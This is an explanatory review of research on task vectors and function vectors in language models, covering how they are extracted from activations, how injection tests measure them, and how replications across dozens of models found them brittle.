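# Are task vectors in language models reliably triggered and stable across prompts and tasks?

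## What a task vector is and what it would mean for one to be reliable

A large language model predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any text it receives it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Take this text:

> France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru: Lima, Canada:

Given the three pairs, a capable model puts most of the probability on "Ottawa", even though the prompt contains no instruction to name capitals. Processing the prompt changes none of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called this in-context learning and studied it in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Each worked pair is a demonstration, and the final input, here "Canada", is the query. Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100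 demonstrations. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training.

Brown and colleagues used "zero-shot" for a prompt that had an instruction in plain English but no demonstrations. Most work on task vectors now uses the term for a prompt with neither, such as "Canada:", which a model could reasonably continue with a population figure or a list of provinces. Accuracy on such prompts starts out low, so a rise is easy to see.

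To get from the example pairs to the answer, the model has to form an internal representation of the task. In 2023, two groups independently found that one vector, a list of a few thousand numbers read from the model's activations, holds much of that representation. If researchers insert the vector while the model processes "Canada:" with no example pairs, the model often answers "Ottawa". *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) calls it a task vector, and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls its version a function vector.

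The terms are used inconsistently. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, treat "task vector" and "function vector" as synonyms, although the two groups made their vectors in different ways. "Task vector" also had an earlier meaning, the difference between a model's weights before and after extra training on a task. Hendel and colleagues knowingly reused the term for vectors in a model's activations, which do not change its weights.

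Dependable task vectors would be useful in practice. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, want to replace long prompts, which require extra computation every time the model runs, with a vector computed once. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, is concerned with safety, because if an intervention on a model's activations works for only one phrasing of a request, an adversary can get round it by rephrasing.

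### The parts of a transformer

Language models of this kind are transformers, and much of the research on their internals follows the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer keeps one vector for each token position in the text. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights that appears in many of these studies, that vector has 4,096 entries. The vector starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer in turn, of which GPT-J has 28, then adds something to the vector at every position. The running total is called the residual stream.

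Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. A multilayer perceptron works on each position separately. Todd and colleagues write the residual stream at the last position, after layer $\ell$, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the multilayer perceptron and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head number $j$ in that layer. After the final layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

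An attention head assigns weights to the current position and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1. It reads a vector from each of those positions and writes their weighted sum into the current position. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, write this as $z_j = \sum_i p(x_i)\,v(x_i)$, where $p$ gives the weights and $v$ gives the vectors the head reads. In the capitals prompt, the model has to produce the answer at the last colon. The colon itself holds no information about capitals, so any information about the task that the model uses there must have arrived through attention heads. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, 448 in all. The largest model that Todd and colleagues used, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, has 5,120.

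Because every head adds its output to the same stream, researchers can record one head's output, average it over many prompts, substitute it for that head's output in another prompt (known as activation patching), or sum it with the outputs of other heads. But later layers respond nonlinearly to the total, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that a vector taken from one prompt will have the same effect in another, so researchers have to test this experimentally.

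### Reading the vector from the residual stream

Hendel and colleagues took the whole residual stream at one place. They wrote their prompts with an arrow between input and output, so the last token before the answer was an arrow. The procedure for a hidden-state task vector goes like this:

1. Write the demonstrations, then a dummy query (some input other than the one to be tested), then the arrow.
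2. Run the model and copy the residual stream at that last arrow after layer $L$. Call the copy $\theta$.
3. Write a new prompt that has only the real query and an arrow.
4. Run the model on the new prompt, overwrite the arrow's residual stream with $\theta$ at layer $L$, and let the remaining layers finish.

Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query in the first step because, with "Canada" there, the stream at the arrow might already have contained "Ottawa", and moving it into the second prompt would have moved the answer along with the task. They also tried stopping the arrow from attending to the query at all, but this worked poorly. Overwriting replaces everything the arrow's position held at that layer but leaves the query's position untouched, so heads in later layers can still read "Canada" from there.

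Behind the procedure is a claim about how in-context learning works. Write $T([S,x])$ for the model's output on demonstrations $S$ and query $x$. The claim is that

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\,\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

so that the early layers ($\mathcal{A}$) squeeze the demonstrations into $\theta$, and the later layers ($f$) apply $\theta$ to the query without going back to the demonstrations. The layer $L$ where one stage ends and the other begins is a free choice. Hendel and colleagues tried different layers on a development set, a batch of examples set aside for the purpose, and kept the best, which lay at an intermediate depth.

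### Building the vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues first tried a similar method. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over many prompts for a task and added the average to a zero-shot prompt. This worked only weakly, so they developed a method with more steps to find the components that carried the task.

First they computed what each head normally writes at the last token when the model is doing task $t$. They used a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly:

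$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Then they scrambled the demonstrations, pairing each input with a random output from the list, so that the prompt no longer showed the task. While the model processed a scrambled prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and noted how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ went up. That rise is the head's causal indirect effect:

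$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Averaged over 25 scrambled prompts per task, and then over tasks (18 of them for GPT-J), it becomes the average indirect effect. The heads with the highest scores form a set $\mathcal{A}$ (the same letter as Hendel's first stage, but a different thing), and the function vector is the sum of their averages for the task:

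$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

They used ten heads for GPT-J, because using more improved accuracy only slightly on most tasks, and between 20 and 100 for the Llama 2 models. They injected the vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, $h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$, about a third of the way through the layers (layer 9 in GPT-J).

The set of heads is the same for every task, and only the averages change. A head that mattered a great deal for translation and for nothing else could get a middling average score and be left out, which would weaken the translation vector. So when a function vector fails on some task, the model may still represent that task well outside those ten heads.

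### A worked example

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose we scramble the capitals prompt into "France: Lima, Japan: Paris, Peru: Tokyo, Canada:" and the model now gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.05. Replacing the output of one head, head A, with its average from intact capitals prompts raises the probability to 0.20. The indirect effect of head A on this prompt is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. If its indirect effects on two more scrambled prompts are 0.09 and 0.06, the average over the three is 0.10. A head that scores 0.002 on the same test contributes little to the task.

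Suppose heads A and B rank highest and the residual stream has only three dimensions. Averaged over the capitals prompts, head A writes (2, 0, 1) and head B writes (1, 2, 0). Their sum, (3, 2, 1), is the function vector.

Now write the same task another way, for instance "The capital of France is Paris", and repeat the averaging. Head A gives (1, 1, 1) and head B gives (0, 2, 1), which sum to (1, 3, 2). To ask whether this is the same vector, researchers usually compute the cosine similarity

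$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Here the top of the fraction is 3·1 + 2·3 + 1·2 = 11. Each vector has length √14, so the bottom is 14, and the cosine is about 0.79. The two vectors are similar without being the same.

A cosine of 0.79 is unremarkable in three dimensions, but it would be notable in 4,096, where two random directions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. However, real activations are not random directions, and their raw cosines can be very misleading. Suppose the stream has a fourth dimension that always holds the value 10, whatever the task. The capitals vectors become (3, 2, 1, 10) and (1, 3, 2, 10), and their cosine rises to 0.97. A vector for an unrelated task, (−2, 3, 0), is exactly perpendicular to (3, 2, 1), but adding the same fourth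 value to both raises their cosine from 0 to 0.88, even though the tasks have nothing in common.

Transformers do have such dimensions. Adler and colleagues cite earlier findings that a few of them dominate similarity measures while contributing little to behaviour, so they subtract the mean from their vectors before comparing them. A cosine of 0.9 between two task vectors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers centred the vectors and what cosine they get for two different tasks.

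### Other recipes in use

A third common recipe is a subtraction. Nadaf averages the final-token residual stream over 15 inputs with correct demonstrations, averages it again over 15 zero-shot prompts, and takes the difference:

$$\mathrm{FV} = \mathbb{E}[h^{(\text{with demonstrations})}] - \mathbb{E}[h^{(\text{without})}]$$

Anything the two kinds of prompt have in common cancels out, including a constant like the 10 in the example. Nadaf then multiplies the vector by a factor $\alpha$ and adds it to the stream, trying values of $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 5 at each layer and reporting the best accuracy. The factor matters because adding, unlike overwriting, leaves the old contents of the stream in place, so a vector that is short relative to the stream may change nothing until it is scaled up. Nadaf calls the result a function vector, although the method doesn't select attention heads.

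The method for choosing heads also varies among function vectors in the original sense. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) scores heads on zero-shot prompts, whereas Todd and colleagues used scrambled ones. Its high-scoring heads in GPT-J are in the middle to late layers, while Todd and colleagues found them mostly in the early-middle layers of the same model. The two studies also used different tasks, so it is hard to say whether the tasks or the scoring caused the difference. Adler and colleagues rank heads without patching, by how far each head's output departs from its average over ordinary text. This takes a single pass through the model, and they report transfer accuracy comparable to that of heads chosen by patching.

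Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, keep the head selection and drop the averaging. Their function vector belongs to one prompt $p$:

$$v_{\mathrm{FV}}(p) = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} a(p)$$

This looks like a technicality, but it decides what a study can find out about reliability.

### Four questions in the word "reliable"

Studies can call task vectors reliable or unreliable based on quite different observations. Reliability involves at least four questions, and a vector can do well on one and badly on another.

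One test of reliability is whether ordinary prompts produce the vector. A user writes a single prompt with perhaps three or five demonstrations, and an average over 100 ten-shot prompts that the model answered correctly cannot show whether that prompt produces the vector. If 60 of the hundred prompts produced a strong vector and 40 produced almost none, the average would still point in the right direction and would probably work. To measure how reliably prompts trigger the vector, researchers have to extract a vector from each prompt separately and inject it, as Wang and colleagues do. However, their quality score is the best accuracy over a range of layers and scaling factors, so it measures how well the vector works at its most favourable setting.

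Training a linear classifier to identify the task from the residual stream is an easier measurement that is easily mistaken for this one. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used both methods, training classifiers at various tokens and patching the stream from those same tokens into zero-shot prompts. The classifiers could identify the task at tokens all along the prompt, but patching restored performance from only a few of them. A successful classifier therefore shows that information about the task is present, but not that the rest of the model can use it in that form.

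To test whether a task produces the same vector each time, researchers change something other than the task, such as the demonstrations, wording, answer format or language, and compare the resulting vectors by cosine similarity or distance. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task from different demonstrations and dummy queries, and found that vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to those for other tasks. This is evidence that the vectors are stable when the demonstrations and dummy queries change, but the study did not test changes in wording.

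Vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects on a model. Researchers extract steering vectors, a close relative of task vectors, in much the same way, but use them to shift a model's behaviour in general. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), seven types of prompt applied to the same data produced steering vectors with similar effects, even though their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. A low cosine between two task vectors is therefore weak evidence that either will fail. Nor does a high cosine prove that both will work, since the similarity may come from shared punctuation in the prompts.

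Transfer is whether a vector extracted from one kind of prompt works in another. Researchers can measure it by injecting the vector into the other kind of prompt and counting correct answers. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each task and tried all 56 ordered pairs, comparing the results with injection into the template the vector came from. This comparison is essential because if a vector fails in every template, including the one it came from, the failure is evidence about the extraction, not about the change of wording.

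Studies also score accuracy after injection in different ways. Todd and colleagues tested only on queries that the model answers correctly when given ten demonstrations, so their percentages are shares of the queries it can already answer. They checked that dropping this filter changes the results little. Li and colleagues kept all the queries and divided accuracy after injection by accuracy with demonstrations. They also required an exact match with one listed answer, which counts correct translations and antonyms as wrong if they aren't listed. The same vector could score 60% under one scheme and 80% under another.

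A vector can transfer well and still differ across prompts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) directly compares vectors from two sets of heads, one chosen for causal effect and the other for outputs that stay similar when the format changes. The vectors from the second set gave smaller gains but were more stable across formats. Within the same model, the choice of heads therefore depends on whether the goal is the strongest effect or the most stable representation.

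A vector can produce correct answers without carrying the intended task. Suppose a vector only raises the probability of every capital city in the vocabulary. If we inject it into "Canada:", the model may well answer "Ottawa", because Ottawa is the capital most closely associated with Canada. Accuracy would look excellent, but the vector would hold only a list of likely answers, and the relation between a country and its capital would have come from the query. Accuracy on ordinary test items cannot distinguish this vector from one that carries the relation itself. Neither can cosine similarity, since a vector that holds only a list of answers could be perfectly stable.

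Kwon and colleagues object that accuracy has been the only established way to compare extraction methods. They propose comparing the model's whole distribution over the possible answers, once with the demonstrations in the prompt and once with the vector in their place:

$$d_{\mathrm{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{demonstrations}} \,\|\, P_{\text{vector}})\,\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they match. In their tests, on four classification datasets and two models, smaller values went with higher accuracy, and most correlations were above 0.6 in absolute value. The measure is stricter than accuracy because the vector has to reproduce the probabilities the model assigns to other answers as well as its top answer. Like accuracy, though, it is limited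 by the choice of test items. If "name the capital" and "name the best-known city" give the same answers for France, Japan and Peru, then vectors carrying those two tasks will be hard to tell apart on those countries by any measure of the output. Distinguishing them requires queries on which the tasks give different answers, such as Canada, where the capital is Ottawa but the best-known city is probably Toronto.

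## Injection tests: the first evidence that task vectors carry over

Hendel et al. and Todd et al. posted their preprints on the same day in October 2023. Both groups injected their vectors into zero-shot prompts and counted how often the model then gave the right answer. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone because they used different tasks, made their vectors in different ways, and shared only one model, GPT-J.

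### Overwriting the residual stream

Hendel and colleagues tested seven open models: GPT-J, three sizes of LLaMA (7, 13 and 30 billion parameters) and three of Pythia (2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion). Some of their 18 tasks involved letters and lists, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet or the first item of a list. The others involved translating single words, changing grammatical forms, such as making a noun plural, or recalling facts, such as a country's capital. Every answer was a single token.

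With only the query to go on, the models got 10–20% right on average. The injected vector brought them to about 80–90% of the accuracy they reached with demonstrations. The averages hide a wide spread, as a few of the individual results show:

| Task and model | Query alone | Query with vector | Query with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital, LLaMA 13B | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Next letter, Pythia 12B | 15% | 96% | 76% |
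| To lowercase, Pythia 2.8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| To lowercase, GPT-J | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| English to Spanish, Pythia 2.8B | 10% | 26% | 76% |
| First item of a list, LLaMA 30B | 96% | 98% | 100% |

GPT-J converts capital letters to lowercase with 100% accuracy when given demonstrations, but with less than 50% accuracy when given the vector. In the smallest Pythia model, the vector for the same task works perfectly. In all three Pythia models, the vector lost more accuracy on English to Spanish than on Spanish to English, while in LLaMA 7B it lost more on Spanish to English. The last row provides almost no evidence, because LLaMA 30B picks the first item of a list almost every time without demonstrations or a vector.

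To check whether a task gives the same vector each time, Hendel and colleagues plotted their 50 vectors per task, all from LLaMA 7B, with t-SNE, a method that lays out high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. Each task formed its own cluster, and related tasks lay near each other. A t-SNE plot doesn't preserve distances, so it can't show how tight the clusters are. The better evidence is that the vectors themselves were closer together within a task than between tasks. Some of that closeness may come from subject matter, because all fifty capitals prompts contain countries and cities, regardless of how the model represents the relation between them.

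*In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* (2024) varied the dummy query and the demonstrations on three tasks with Llama 2, and found that task vectors were more sensitive to the dummy query than to the demonstrations. This complicates the earlier evidence, because the dummy query is supposed to be a placeholder.

Hendel and colleagues also tested vectors that conflicted with the prompt. They gave the model demonstrations of one task and overwrote the last token's stream with the vector for another task that takes the same inputs. When the demonstrations put verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. It followed the vector 78% of the time with demonstrations of "last item of the list" and a vector for "first item", and 77% of the time with demonstrations of "next letter" and a vector for "uppercase".

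This bears directly on their claim that the later layers don't go back to the demonstrations. Overwriting the stream erases what the last token has already gathered, but heads in later layers could still read the demonstrations. The answers mostly did not follow the demonstrations, though the test covered only three pairs of tasks.

### What selecting heads added

Todd and colleagues first tried adding the averaged residual stream to GPT-J at layer 12, and the model gave the right antonym on 24.3% of zero-shot prompts. This suggested that the averaged vector contained some information about the task, but function vectors did much better.

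Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and three sizes of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) on more than 40 tasks. They focused on six: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals of countries, English to French, past tense and plurals. The chosen heads were only about 2–3% of each model's total. Each had little effect alone, with the strongest head in GPT-J having an average indirect effect of about five percentage points and the strongest in the largest Llama 2 less than four.

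They tested the vectors on zero-shot prompts and on prompts with ten scrambled demonstrations. Averaged over the six tasks, accuracy before and after injection was as follows:

| Model and vector | Scrambled, before | Scrambled, after | Zero-shot, before | Zero-shot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, averaged stream | 39.1% | 79.5% | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
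| GPT-NeoX, function vector | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The gap between 9.5% and 57.5% is the main argument for selecting heads. It probably exaggerates the advantage somewhat, since these tests injected vectors at layer 9 in GPT-J, and the averaged stream's 24.3% came at layer 12. The whole stream may still carry the task well despite the low figure. Hendel and colleagues got 68% on antonyms in GPT-J by overwriting the stream, although their word list was different and GPT-J already did fairly well on it without a vector.

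Scrambled prompts are much easier than zero-shot prompts because they still show the format and the kind of answer wanted, so the vector only has to supply the relation between input and output. On a zero-shot prompt, it has to supply all three. The effect also varied by task. In a separate zero-shot run on GPT-J, the function vector scored 83% on capitals, 48% on antonyms and 20% on the past tense. It had little effect on a few other tasks, including synonyms and the sentiment of film reviews. On 34 further tasks, mean zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46% in GPT-J and 74% in the largest Llama 2 model.

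Todd and colleagues also tested whether a function vector is only a list of likely answers. They converted it directly into a distribution over tokens, as the model does with the stream after its final layer. For the capitals vector, "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" ranked near the top. They then built a new vector to match the function vector's top 100 tokens and injected that instead. Accuracy fell from 48% to 5% on antonyms, but only from 83% to 58% on capitals. The favoured words therefore explain almost none of the function vector's effect on antonyms, though they may explain much of its effect on capitals.

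Antonyms also rule out another simple account, on which the vector is a fixed step from one word to another. If adding $v$ to "big" gave "small", and adding $v$ to "small" gave "big", then

$$\text{big} + v + v = \text{big}$$

and $v$ would have to be zero. The antonym vector isn't zero, and it works in both directions, so later layers must be doing something with it that depends on the word. The layer results fit this explanation. Injecting a function vector in the early or middle layers worked best, and about two-thirds of the way through the model the effect fell to nearly nothing, presumably because too few layers remained to carry out the task.

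### New templates and ordinary sentences

All of these function vectors came from prompts in one template, with "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output. Todd and colleagues injected them into GPT-J prompts in 20 other templates, which used labels such as "Input:" and "Output:", an arrow, or different line breaks. The vectors clearly worked outside their own template, raising mean accuracy from 32.3% to 76.2% with scrambled demonstrations and from 6.2% to 40.0% zero-shot. Todd and colleagues described this as similar to the results with the original template, despite higher variance, which is generous because zero-shot accuracy was 17.5 points below the original 57.5%. Its standard deviation was 16.7 points, so some combinations of task and template must have done a lot worse than the mean.

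They then tried ordinary sentences, such as "The word 'x', means", with the query word in place of x. They added the vector at the end of the sentence and again at every generated token, and counted an answer as correct if it appeared within the first five tokens (ten for capitals). GPT-J alone almost never produced an antonym in these sentences, but with the antonym vector it did so 46–68% of the time, depending on the sentence. It produced antonyms 53% of the time even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for".

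The choice of sentence mattered more for other tasks. The plural vector scored 83% after "The word 'x', means" and 36% after "When I think of x, I usually". The same two sentences gave 49% and 16% for the past tense, and 51% and 19% for French. These figures are not comparable with the zero-shot ones, because the model had several tokens to produce the answer and received the vector at each one. Repeated injection also sometimes made GPT-J continue in French after giving the French word, although the demonstrations had shown only single words.

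### Adding vectors together

If function vectors behave like references to functions, it might be possible to do arithmetic with them. Todd and colleagues used lists of countries and took vectors for three tasks: copying the first item, copying the last item, and naming the capital of the first. From these they computed a vector for a fourth task, naming the capital of the last country:

$$v^{*}_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

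This should work if each vector is the sum of a part for the position in the list and a part for what to do with the item. The "first" and "copy" parts then cancel, leaving "last" and "capital".

In GPT-J, the computed vector scored 60%, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from demonstrations of the task and 32% for the demonstrations themselves. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the computed vector scored 37% and the extracted one 73%, while in the 70-billion-parameter model both scored above 90%. Composition worked poorly on some other tasks. When the task was to translate the last word into French, the computed vector scored 6% in GPT-J, compared with 45% for demonstrations. These results fit the paper's claim that composition works "to some extent". The differences between models also suggest that success in one model is weak evidence of success in another.

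### What an injection test can prove

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of patching. Copying activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour. Copying activations from the corrupted prompt into the intact one tests whether the activations they replace are necessary to maintain it. A component can pass one test and fail the other. If a model has two routes to the answer and either is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking one in an intact prompt changes nothing because the other still produces the answer.

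Injecting a task vector into a zero-shot prompt tests whether the vector is sufficient to evoke the task in that model and that kind of prompt. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers often call a sufficient component "the mechanism", which would also require it to be necessary and unique. But they count transfer to new kinds of prompt, citing Todd's experiments, as a step towards that stronger claim.

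The conflict test suggests that the model uses hidden-state vectors even when the prompt contains real demonstrations, at least in three cases. For function vectors, better evidence came later, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025). In 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring function-vector heads with their averages across tasks, which removes whatever is specific to the current task. Accuracy with ten demonstrations fell substantially, and much further than when they replaced the outputs of randomly chosen heads in the same way. So ordinary in-context learning depends on these heads, although they may write other things besides the function vector.

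Todd and colleagues scored heads one at a time, so they would have missed two heads that help only in combination, since each would score zero alone. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show more generally that patching single components usually can't establish whether an effect will hold once other components change. This is a reason to expect that function vectors leave out some relevant heads, but it doesn't undermine the accuracy figures, which came from injecting the sum of the heads' outputs.

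Both groups also injected at a layer they had chosen because it worked well, so their accuracy figures show the vector at its best. A middle layer seems to be a safe choice. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina found that performance peaked around layer 15 of Llama-3-8B across 3,096 tasks.

Averaging is the more serious problem when judging whether prompts reliably trigger task vectors. Each of Hendel's vectors came from a single prompt, so they are closer to what one ordinary prompt produces than Todd's 100-prompt averages are, although the published accuracies are means over many vectors. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) compared injecting individual task vectors with injecting their mean, and the mean consistently did better, probably because single prompts produce noisy versions of the vector and averaging cancels the noise. If so, Todd's accuracies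 overstate what one prompt can reliably produce. Averaging over queries can also mislead. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out that a steering vector that helps on average can have no effect, or do harm, on individual inputs.

### How strong the claims of robustness were

Hendel and colleagues made the narrower claim that the vector is "stable within tasks and not highly influenced by" the dummy query or the demonstrations. Their evidence for this came from one model and one prompt format. They acknowledged that their tasks were simple and that more complex ones might need more than one vector.

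Todd and colleagues went further, calling function vectors "robust to changes in context" in their abstract and "remarkably robust" in the body of the paper. They explain that the vectors typically trigger the task even in contexts that look nothing like the original prompts. They tested this transfer by taking a vector from one template and showing that it has an effect in others, often a large one, though usually smaller than the effect of demonstrations. They did not extract a new vector from each of the 20 templates and compare it with the original, so their tests don't show whether the vector itself stays the same when the wording changes.

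## Repeating the test on many models and with other extraction settings

Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues together tested eleven models, all released by 2023. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on up to 36 open models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to test whether the earlier results hold more widely. They used 11 tasks from the original studies: antonyms, the past tense, capitals of countries, and single-word translation in both directions between English and French, Spanish, German and Italian. They could not run hidden-state task vectors on the Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 families because of software changes, which left 29 models for that method.

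For each pair of a model and a task, they injected the vector into zero-shot prompts and divided the resulting accuracy by what the same model scored with five demonstrations. A model that gets 80% with demonstrations and 60% with the vector has recovered 75% of its five-shot accuracy. The table shows what share of the model-task pairs passed each level:

| Five-shot accuracy recovered | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, after search | Hidden-state task vector |
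|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The default settings stay close to the original method. They use a small number of heads (2 or 16, or up to 64 in models above 14 billion parameters) and leave the vector at its original strength. The search covered eight head counts, from 2 to 1,024, and eight strengths, from half to 64 times the original. The figures in all three columns come from the best layer for each pair.

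With default settings, function vectors reached 90% of five-shot accuracy in only one in five pairs. Even after the search, about a quarter of the pairs didn't reach half of five-shot accuracy. Da Silva and colleagues call the methods "extremely brittle".

This contradicts the 2023 results less than it seems to. Hendel and colleagues' 80–90% was an average, and some of their own vectors, such as English to Spanish in the smallest Pythia model, would fall below even the lowest level in the table. The replication also agrees with the original where the two overlap. In GPT-J, hidden-state vectors did decently on all the tasks, as Hendel and colleagues had found, but in Qwen2 7B, a newer model of similar size, the vectors failed on many. A mistake in the replication would probably have affected the GPT-J results too, so the difference more likely comes from the models.

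Eight of the eleven tasks are translations, and four of those are from English, which was the hardest direction. A list with more grammar and general knowledge tasks might well have given higher totals.

### Why the figures are generous

The formula in *Steering off Course* takes the highest accuracy across layers on the test words, which makes the vectors look better than they would in use. Someone replacing a prompt with a vector has to pick the layer before seeing the test answers, as Hendel and colleagues did using their development set.

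Some of that highest score is luck. In a model with 32 layers, the full search for function vectors tries 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 settings per task and tests each on 50 words. An accuracy of 60% on 50 words has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If ten settings all had a true accuracy of 60% and their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 71% on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, because every setting is tested on the same words and neighbouring layers behave alike.

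The score also doesn't subtract the model's zero-shot accuracy. If a model gets 30% of zero-shot prompts right and 60% with five demonstrations, a vector that did nothing would still reach the 50% level.

Da Silva and colleagues also averaged accuracy over all layers instead of using only the best layer. Hidden-state vectors did much worse on this average, so they must work at some layers and fail at many others. The best layer varied widely between models and between tasks, and some models responded at no layer. Tikhonov and colleagues found a peak around layer 15 in a single model, and it would be risky to use that layer in another model.

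All of this strengthens the negative result, because a vector that can't recover half of the five-shot accuracy at the best of about two thousand settings won't do so at a setting chosen in advance.

### Patterns in the failures

The only clear pattern for function vectors was that many models did poorly on translation out of English. This task was weak with 2, 16 or 32 heads and improved with 64 or 128, while translation into English, the grammar tasks and capitals worked best with relatively few. Translation out of English may need more heads because the vector has to encode the target language as well as the instruction to translate, whereas these models tend to produce English anyway.

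The number of heads matters for theory as well as accuracy, because Todd and colleagues based their method on the idea that a handful of heads carries the task, often called localisation. In GPT-J, this holds very well for the country-to-capital task, where a vector made from 2 of the model's 448 heads nearly matched the best result. In Mistral 7B (version 0.3), the vector for the same task had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512.

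As Da Silva and colleagues argue, this is evidence against localisation for that model and task, but there are two other possible explanations. First, adding heads makes the vector longer as well as more complete, and the extra length could explain the success. The published Mistral comparison covers only strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, although the search went up to 64. Second, a few heads may produce most of the effect but rank low in the causal ranking, in which case a vector of 128 heads would succeed because it finally includes them.

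Some evidence supports the second explanation. In GPT-J, a few heads score highly on every task, but in Llama 3.1 8B the high-scoring heads change from task to task. A ranking averaged over tasks, such as Yin and Steinhardt's average over 37 tasks, would therefore suit GPT-J much better than Llama 3.1 8B.

Post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, affected the two methods differently. Function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models than in their base models, especially where the base model had done badly, and the advantage was larger when the vector included more heads. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that post-training spreads access to the task over more heads. Hidden-state vectors mostly did the same or worse after post-training. The suggestion doesn't explain their decline, because these vectors take in the whole residual stream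 and a wider spread of heads shouldn't hurt them.

Size helped with hidden-state vectors, which worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more. But function vectors did especially poorly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The researchers compared the models' design features, such as the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size and type of attention, and found none that predicted failure. They couldn't separate the effects of these features from those of training data, because no two model families share the same training.

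### Tasks about behaviour

All eleven of those tasks have a short correct answer. An earlier paper, *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, included some that don't. In it, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) compared function vectors with in-context vectors in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. In-context vectors come from the difference in activations between contrasting examples of a behaviour, and they are added to every layer, whereas a function vector is added to only one.

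Function vectors did better on all the precise tasks (antonyms, synonyms, capitalisation and capitals), while in-context vectors did better on the two behavioural ones, rewriting toxic sentences and continuing a negative sentence in a positive tone. On the second behavioural task, the function vector pushed the model away from the positive tone. In-context vectors also had a reliability problem, since vectors made from different demonstrations of the same task had vastly different effects, even with the same number of demonstrations and the same strength.

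The comparison wasn't quite even, because Brumley and colleagues tuned the strength of the in-context vectors but left function vectors at their natural strength, reasoning that the method has no setting for it. The later replication multiplied the function vector by a number, which made the method work on many models where it had otherwise failed.

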